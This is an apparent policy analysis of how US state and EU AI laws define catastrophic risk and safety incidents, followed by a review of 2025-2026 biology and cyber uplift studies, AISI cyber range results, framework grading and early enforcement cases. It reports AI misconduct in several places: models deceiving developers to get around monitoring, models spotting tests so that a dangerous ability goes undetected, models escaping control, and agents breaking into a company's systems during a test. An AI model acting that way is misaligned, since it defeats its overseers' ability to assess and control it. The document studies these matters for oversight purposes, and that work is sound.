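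The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that each pathway in SB 53 involves a capability that previously required expert knowledge. A search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through manufacturing one. The committee took this approach from Newsom's expert group, which had recommended focusing on "marginal risk", the danger that models add to what earlier technologies already made possible.

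This pathway omits conventional explosives. If someone used a model's advice to build a truck bomb that killed 60 people, the harm would fall outside SB 53, even if the advice was expert-level. It would also have fallen outside the original RAISE Act. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that it was a harm of comparable severity.

### Whether a cyberattack directed by people counts

SB 1047 covered an attack on a power grid whether a person or a model directed it, because it was enough for the model to provide precise instructions. But this provision applied only to critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. SB 53 removed that limit, so a sufficiently destructive attack on a hotel chain could count, but it requires the attack to involve conduct by the model with no meaningful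 human oversight, intervention or supervision.

An attack directed by people therefore probably falls outside SB 53. The words about oversight come before both "a cyberattack" and the list of crimes, and most naturally apply to both. Suppose a criminal gang uses Alder's model to map a utility's network, write the program that exploits a flaw and plan the timing, while a gang member approves each step. The attack probably would not count because a human supervised it throughout, even though Alder's model may have made it possible.

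The state could respond that "meaningful" oversight is oversight by someone trying to prevent harm, so a criminal's supervision doesn't count. In support, it could point out that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and that its findings mention both malicious use and "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". This reading is strained, because the definition refers to human oversight in general. The argument is weaker in New York, where the legislature removed the reference to hacking from its findings, and in Illinois, where the act has no findings.

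The evasion pathway requires the model itself to evade Alder's control. The state might also try this pathway if the gang had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, but then the gang would have evaded Alder's control.

Cases with a little human supervision are harder. Suppose the gang chooses a target, leaves the model to work for three days, and returns only to collect the ransom. SB 1047's pathway for crimes would have covered this more easily, because it allowed "limited" human supervision. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide whether choosing the target was a meaningful intervention. If the court counted only human involvement in carrying out the attack, the definition would cover more attacks as models became able to work alone for longer.

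This gap affects companies' frameworks as well as the reporting of disasters. OpenAI's cyber tiers cover models that help a small organization attack on a larger scale, even if people direct the attack. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company could therefore argue that its promises about attacks directed by people are not legally part of its framework, and that the state cannot penalize it for breaking them.

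A model that can attack a grid under supervision may also be able to do so without it. The developer would then have to assess the model for unsupervised attacks, and some of the same safeguards would help against both kinds of attack. That reduces the gap before release, but it doesn't make an attack directed by people reportable afterward.

### Crimes by the model and evasion of control

SB 53 covers four crimes apart from cyberattacks: murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by deception. SB 1047 covered any offense in California's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53's list omits arson, so if a model controlling industrial machines burned down a port without killing anyone, the state would have to show that the model had carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

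These clauses require a court to imagine that a human had done what the model did. This is simple enough for the physical act, but murder also depends on a person's state of mind. The laws do not specify whether a court should infer intent from the model's written reasoning and repeated attempts or look only at its outward conduct.

The evasion pathway covers a model that escapes control and causes a catastrophe without committing a listed crime, but it doesn't clearly cover a model that causes one by mistake. Suppose a utility uses a model to balance electricity supply, and the model issues a faulty instruction that causes a blackout in which 60 hospital patients die. This disaster would probably fall outside SB 53, because nobody built a weapon, attacked a computer or lost control of the model in the usual sense. The EU code, by contrast, explicitly directs developers to consider major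 accidents and risks to critical infrastructure.

### Material contribution and foreseeability

A catastrophe usually has several causes, so each law needs a test for whether the model's part was large enough. In March 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* described a draft covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to the model. The final bill instead used "caused or materially enabled", and SB 53 uses "materially contribute".

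Suppose a group makes a weapon in eight months with a model's help and would have needed twelve without it. Under the March draft, a court would have had to decide whether four extra months made the task significantly more difficult. "Enabled" suggests that the group could not realistically have succeeded without the model, although a court might accept less. "Contribute" is easier to satisfy, because a model can contribute even when the group would have succeeded without it. SB 53 therefore seems to have a looser causal test than SB 1047, even though its list of pathways is narrower in most respects.

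None of the three laws enacted so far explains how much contribution is "material". Developers can estimate a model's effect by testing for uplift, but the result depends on what they compare the model with. If a group that used a model to cause harm could have gotten the same advice from a rival's model, the developer could argue that its own model added nothing. Every developer could make the same argument, leaving none responsible for help that they all provided. A sensible court would reject this argument, but the laws' wording does not rule it out.

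The original RAISE Act had a more detailed test for harm inflicted by another person. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm through reasonable design, security or safety measures. The amended act replaced this test with a clause that lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. The California and Illinois laws have no such clause, though a developer there could presumably make the same argument about causation.

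The causal test in SB 53 covers what the developer did with the model, including its "storage". If someone stole the weights and used them in an attack, the state could still argue that the developer's poor storage contributed to the harm.

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". "Material" describes the size or seriousness of the risk, whereas "materially" in "materially contribute" describes the developer's part in the harm. A remote possibility mentioned once in a meeting might be foreseeable but not material. A developer does not have to foresee a particular attack. Foreseeing the general danger that a model could help someone with biological weapons should be enough.

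Requiring that a risk be foreseeable makes sense in a law about planning, because nobody can prepare for a danger that nobody could have imagined. The requirement works less well after a disaster. If a model caused mass deaths through one of the listed pathways but in a way no expert had anticipated, the developer could argue that no "catastrophic risk" had existed in the legal sense. SB 1047 defined critical harm by the harm itself and left foreseeability to the question of whether the developer took reasonable care.

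### What the definitions exclude

SB 53 does not count the risk from information in a model's output if the public can already find that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. If a model combined information from forty published papers into a single set of instructions, a developer could have argued under SB 1047 that every fact was already public. That argument is weaker under SB 53, because forty separate papers are not similar in form to one set of instructions.

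SB 53 is also stricter in that no foundation model can count as a public source, whereas SB 1047 could have counted a smaller model that the bill did not cover. The public-source exclusion applies only to information, so it would not protect a developer whose model used well-known techniques to carry out an attack itself.

The three state laws also exclude a fall in the value of shares. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Without the exclusion, a large enough fall might meet the dollar threshold even though nothing had been destroyed. A company's market value can drop by billions in a day and recover within a week, and a bad product launch could wipe $1 billion off a developer's own value. The exclusion would not apply if a model stole the shares themselves, or $2 billion in cryptocurrency,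 because the owners would have lost property.

Lawful activity by the federal government is excluded too. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation, the developer would not have to treat the resulting damage as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or anything done by a foreign government. It is less clear whether it covers a private contractor working for the military.

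Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded only if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little to the main test, but it confirms that a developer is still covered when someone connects its model to hacking tools and the model materially contributes to the harm.

### Critical safety incidents

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical terms. It must fall into one of four categories:

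| Event | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

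Lawmakers added the injury requirement to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control late in the process. According to the California committee's analysis, they limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" to address opposition. Companies therefore do not have to report every suspicious login, and officials have fewer reports to review.

It also produces strange results. If a thief steals a model and uses it to injure one person, even slightly, the theft is reportable. If the thief instead uses the model to do $900 million of damage and injures nobody, the theft is not reportable under that category. The theft is also not reportable on the day it happens, when officials might still help contain it.

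A failed or limited attack can also go unreported. Suppose a customer uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and kills 12 people. If nobody stole the weights, the developer never lost control, and the model deceived no one, the only remaining reporting category is the one for a catastrophic risk that materializes. The developer could argue that the risk did not materialize, because the definition refers to a risk of harm to more than 50 people. The state could reply that the category requires only "harm", with no minimum number of people, and that the risk materialized when someone released the agent. The state's reading fits the purpose of incident reporting better, but the text supports either one.

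SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act were broader. Under both, stolen weights or a critical failure of controls could be reportable without any injury if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm or provided evidence that the risk had increased. The EU code also covers some events that hurt nobody. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites its deadlines for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches.

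California's whistleblower section has its own, broader definition, which also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to property damage or loss. This definition mainly affects which employees the section protects and does not widen the duty to report. Illinois uses the narrower definition throughout.

### Five cases

In each of the following invented cases, the model contributed substantially, the risk was foreseeable, and no public source offered the same help.

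| Case | SB 1047 | EU AI Act and code | Original RAISE Act | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon made with a model's advice kills 60 people | Very probably | Yes | No, unless injuries bring the total to 100 | Yes, if the advice was expert-level |
| People direct a grid attack that costs $1.2 billion | Yes, if the model attacked or gave precise instructions | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
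| An unsupervised model carries out that grid attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if property losses exceed $1 billion |
| A model breaks into a company, with $20 million in damage and no injuries | No | Possibly, as evidence of a wider risk | No | No |
| A model's attack makes share prices fall by $3 billion but does little other damage | Arguable | Possibly | Arguable | No |

The chemical weapon's 60 deaths would almost certainly be "mass casualties" in the ordinary sense. They exceed SB 53's threshold by ten but fall 40 short of the original RAISE Act's. A real chemical attack that killed 60 people would probably injure many others, which could bring the total up to the higher threshold. Under the three state laws, the developer would also have to report the deaths as a critical safety incident.

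The EU code treats a grid attack directed by people as a cyber risk, because the model makes it easier for malicious people to carry out a large attack. The original RAISE Act had no separate cyberattack pathway and covered crimes only when the model acted without meaningful human intervention. The act included crimes that a model might "aid", but that condition would still apply to them.

Under SB 53, the attack would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk regardless of the amount of damage, even if 60 people also died in the blackout. It would not be a critical safety incident either, unless the attackers had used stolen model weights or the attack fit another category of incident.

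All the definitions can cover the unsupervised grid attack, although under SB 53 the developer might argue that much of the $1.2 billion was lost business. That argument would not matter if the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

The break-in did far too little damage to be a critical harm or a catastrophe in itself. But catastrophic and systemic risk concern what could happen next. A model that breaks into one company on its own may be able to do $1 billion of damage elsewhere, so the developer might need to revise its risk assessment.

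The developer is less likely to have to report the break-in. In the three states, it would have to do so only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category requires, or if another category applied. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have been more likely to require a report, provided the break-in showed that the danger of critical harm had grown. The EU code would require one if the breach was serious. Models did break into real companies several times in 2026.

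Suppose an unsupervised model hacks a listed company and causes $5 million of damage, and investors panic, cutting the value of the company's shares by $3 billion. The three state laws exclude the fall in share value and count only the $5 million. SB 1047 had no such exclusion, so the state could have argued that the fall was "damage" resulting from a crime. The phrase "rights in money or property" in the original RAISE Act might also have covered it. Under the EU code, a developer would consider whether the model could disrupt the economy at scale, and a temporary fall in one company's shares would be weak evidence of that.

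### For and against numerical lines

Numerical thresholds make a law more predictable. A company and the attorney general can both tell that a defamatory answer or a $2 million fraud is outside SB 53. Thresholds also make it harder for an official to apply the law too broadly. In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined a governor trying to shut down the chatbot Grok over political content. Another replied that mean posts would be very hard to present as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill's clause on comparable harms would have given the governor a little more room, but it still required a grave harm to public safety and security.

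The particular numbers are harder to defend. New York lowered its threshold from 100 people to more than 50 when it adopted California's wording, and another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets its threshold for "critical harm" at 100. No scientific finding justifies treating 51 victims as a catastrophe but not 50. Every numerical threshold has this weakness, but legislators often have to choose one.

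A more serious problem is that the numerical thresholds can be applied precisely only after a disaster. Before release, a developer can test whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, but it cannot tell whether an attack would kill 40 people or 4,000. This hardly matters for biological weapons, because a model that gives expert help creates a risk far above the threshold. It matters more for cyberattacks, where damage may range from a few thousand dollars to billions, so two honest developers could test equally capable models and disagree about whether the risk reached $1 billion.

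The numbers are therefore reasonable for deciding which dangers a framework must address, but not for deciding which incidents must be reported, because officials need to hear about small failures that could lead to large ones. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control would work better if they covered any event that showed a serious increase in risk, as SB 1047's definition did.

### For and against a closed list of pathways

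With a closed list, developers know which tests to prepare, and the law stays focused on dangers that general-purpose AI plausibly increases. The EU's open-ended duty to look for other systemic risks covers more dangers, but companies may spend their effort compiling long lists of possible harms, and officials may struggle to show that a company should have included a harm it left out. SB 53's list also overlaps with the risks that companies' own frameworks already covered, so the companies had tests and safeguards to build on.

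A disaster can therefore fall outside the law because of how it happened, even if it does as much harm as one that is covered. The hospital deaths in the blackout, for example, would not count if a faulty instruction caused them. The California committee warned that a flaw in a widely used model could cause failures across healthcare and finance, but none of SB 53's pathways covers accidents. None covers large-scale manipulation either, which the EU code requires developers to examine.

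Accidents and manipulation are difficult to add to the definition, because legislators would have to separate catastrophic cases from the ordinary errors and persuasion of a product that millions of people use. Cyberattacks directed by people are easier to add. Legislators could cover them by removing the words about human oversight from the pathway that includes cyberattacks. The $1 billion threshold, the single-incident condition and the material contribution test would still exclude ordinary hacking.

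## 2025 to 2026: What studies show about testing models and judging frameworks

All of these definitions assume that someone can tell, before a disaster, whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon or can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. Researchers can now judge a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with some confidence, at least on practice networks. Findings on biological weapons vary widely, depending largely on whether a study's participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

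### Biology at a computer

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that lets testers compare a model's score with experts'. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reports that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60 percent. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which major AI companies use, requires models to work through biology tasks with software tools. The leading models match or exceed human experts on it too.

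These scores measure the model alone, whereas most companies' biological thresholds are about uplift. Researchers measure uplift by comparing the results of people given a model with those of people given only the internet. Anthropic defends this comparison on the grounds that the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

The largest gains come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program and had studied science or engineering, each worked under one condition. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from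 2025.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online.

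The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. The novices evidently did not make full use of the models' abilities, so a more skilled user might gain more than this study measured.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The exercise used a harmless virus. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out themselves which materials and equipment to use.

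The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

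The trial could also have missed a real effect because there were so few successes in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results favored the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of that group succeeded, against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of that group completed each of 21 steps.

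Because the planned analysis was weak, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean AI access lowered the chance of success.

This trial found no significant uplift but did not rule out a doubling of a novice's chances, so a developer could fairly emphasize the first point and an official the second. The trial would not settle their disagreement, because California, New York and Illinois do not specify how much help is too much.

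Expert opinion was a poor substitute for running the experiment. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the group with models would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a rare attempt to translate uplift into the chance of a disaster, but it relies on the judgment of people who had just overestimated how well novices would do.

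### Why the two results differ

The computer study and the laboratory trial used largely the same generation of models, but the top of the laboratory trial's range (2.62) is just below the bottom of the computer study's (2.63). Although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, a company that relied only on the computer study would think its model far more useful to a novice than would a company that relied only on the laboratory trial.

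One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The participants' opinions support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who had models thought less of them as the weeks passed, while those without grew more confident that a model would have helped.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that required a plan before the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) finished. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.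 Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method. If all 12 who finished were among those 29, the success rate for the hands-on work was as high as 41 percent.

Choosing the materials required no manual skill, so lack of practice cannot explain those failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but even with better advice, many novices may still be unable to do the lab work.

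*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, warns against treating laboratory inexperience as a security strategy, because the simplest forms of misuse may need only basic skills. AISI's studies point to a larger effect than the 2025 trial did. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus when they used models as when they used the internet. AISI also found that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure does not contradict the 2025 trial, because writing a plan is closer to what the computer study measured, but the finding about laboratory tasks is harder to reconcile with the trial.

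### How developers test for biological uplift

Companies usually have to base release decisions on much smaller studies than these. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

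*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of this kind and lists uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 partly because of the results. With so few people in a group, one unusually able participant could noticeably change such a ratio.

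Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create a biological weapon. Strengthening safeguards when in doubt works well when tests are weak, but it leaves a company without guidance on when it can relax them.

By 2026 Anthropic was testing people with much more knowledge. In trials for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training worked on difficult biology plans. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, none of them produced a plan for a catastrophe that expert graders considered both workable and greatly improved by the model.

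In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but not as having crossed the threshold for new ones. Anthropic called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help groups with ample resources. A trial with novices would provide little evidence about such groups, because their members would need less explanation, could divide the work, and would have more than eight weeks.

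The comparison group can matter as much as the participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a test of whether novices planning a biological attack got more help from Reflection's Beam model than from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The trial was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

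Even a large trial of this design would measure only how much Beam helps beyond Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 already helps novices a lot, Beam could help them just as much and show no uplift. The comparison also fits SB 53 badly, because another foundation model is not a public source under the act. The laboratory trial fits the act much better because it blocked AI models for its comparison group.

### Cyberattacks, with and without a person

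The first cyber tests resembled the biology trials. AISI commissioned RAND to test whether models help less skilled attackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) split 157 people into roughly equal groups with and without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, each participant attempted practice attacks involving networks, operating systems and software flaws. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

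Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the models were better at helping people start than at helping them finish.

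RAND published the study on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published a second one that made its results look outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants in the first study had been allowed eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze.

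The models were newer, and they were acting directly instead of advising someone in a chat window. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that uplift describes this kind of risk poorly. When a model can do the whole job, the user's skill hardly matters, and a trial of how well people use a chatbot will miss most of the danger.

AISI therefore also tests models alone, on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model has to break in, move from machine to machine and take control, as a real intruder would. The table shows results from three of these ranges.

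| Range | What the model must do | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a person | By May, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system in 7 steps | By May, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Break into a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | By December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed |

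The figures for the first two ranges come from AISI and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Zero Energy figures come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The EconoTimes article explains that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

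In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. By December, two models could reliably solve a harder network by finding routes its designers had not intended. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

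Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result still matters because SB 53's cyber pathway covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and AISI measured this ability directly. The test does not show whether such an attack would cause $1 billion in damage, which depends on the target and on how quickly someone noticed.

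Developers also report that their models are improving. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released by then. On its internal tests, they matched or exceeded Mythos 5. These results show progress, but an official would also need to know what score would require stronger safeguards under the company's framework.

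### From a test score to a real risk

The lack of defenders may be the biggest gap in the cyber tests. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked active defenders, defensive tools, and penalties for setting off alarms. A real security team might cut off an intruder after the third of 32 steps. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests should now include active defenders, but such tests cost more to build, and their results would depend partly on the defenders' skill. Defenders also have AI, and tests of attack alone don't measure how much it helps them.

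Safeguards are another reason a test score does not measure real risk. Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who stole its weights, but a paying customer may get much less. In RAND's trial with human participants, half of those with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of that half had to ask at least three more times. In the computer-based biology study, however, nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues attribute the poor evidence about safeguards partly to how fast companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to test the protections under realistic conditions.

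For an open model, test results with safeguards off matter more, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 before its planned open release in July 2026. CAISI (2026) reported that the model performed well below the latest frontier models at writing programs that exploit flaws and on The Last Ones. That reassurance may be brief, because open models trailed the frontier by only six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, and AISI later found smaller gaps.

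Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a dangerous ability may therefore go undetected before release.

These problems affect what a legal duty to test can achieve. A company that repeated RAND's 2025 trial in good faith might have concluded that its chatbot gave attackers little help, and published a truthful summary that could have been out of date before anyone read it. Only about eight months separated AISI's report of the first success on The Last Ones from its results on Zero Energy. The six-monthly updates that the EU code normally requires suit this pace better than SB 53's yearly review of frameworks.

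Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. The state laws already require large developers to summarize their risk assessments. These summaries would be more useful if they specified the participants, comparison group, exact models and date, because without those details the studies above could be cited to support almost any conclusion.

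### Grading the frameworks

Good tests are of limited use if a framework does not specify what the company will do about the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI risk management, examined what twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each score.

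Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that followed the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
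| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column is more useful because it is harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The criteria come from aviation and nuclear power, and a company might reasonably object that no AI company can yet meet those industries' standards. Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow methods such as internal audit from other industries but still have to invent some of the methods for analyzing AI risk. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

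Under the criteria, a company scores higher if it states in measurable terms how much risk it will accept, which test results would signal too much risk, and how well its safeguards must then work. Alder, the invented company with twenty practice networks, would probably get credit for treating two successful break-ins as the point when it must act. It would get more if its framework also specified in advance how rarely attackers may get past the safeguards. Its promise to keep risk "low" would earn very little credit. All twelve real companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

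Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, similarly calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. For example, after problems came to light in cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Outsiders can't tell how much the estimate rose, or how far it is from a level at which Anthropic would stop.

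Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This weakness matters a great deal for SB 53. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise just by discussing one. They conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of SB 53.

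Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors, so the whole industry could become more dangerous while no single company exceeds its own limit.

The researchers derived the scoring criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write, and other experts might have chosen different weights. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a cutoff of ten networks might have earned Alder as much credit as a cutoff of two. They also scored documents instead of conduct, so a careless company with a polished framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have since rewritten or added to their documents, so the 2025 scores are not a reliable guide to what companies now promise.

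A low score on SaferAI's scale does not mean that a framework breaks the law, since even one that covers all ten matters in SB 53 could score poorly. A company with such a framework would have more trouble with the EU code, because the code's demands for measurable risk tiers and a justification of the remaining risk are close to the criteria on which all twelve companies did badly in 2025.

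## February to December 2026: The first incidents and enforcement actions

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. A much more serious event followed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. California sued OpenAI that November.

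### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

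OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model, writing that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, based on proxy tests and the judgment of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

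Critics rejected both OpenAI's reading of the documents and its evidence. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, OpenAI broke its promise whether or not the model was autonomous. If it required them only for autonomous models, a court would have to examine whether the proxy tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no minimum quality for tests.

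The act does not specify how judges should interpret a company's framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good argument for interpreting frameworks the same way, since otherwise a company would gain by drafting vaguely. An honest belief in its own interpretation would protect OpenAI only in part, because the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework.

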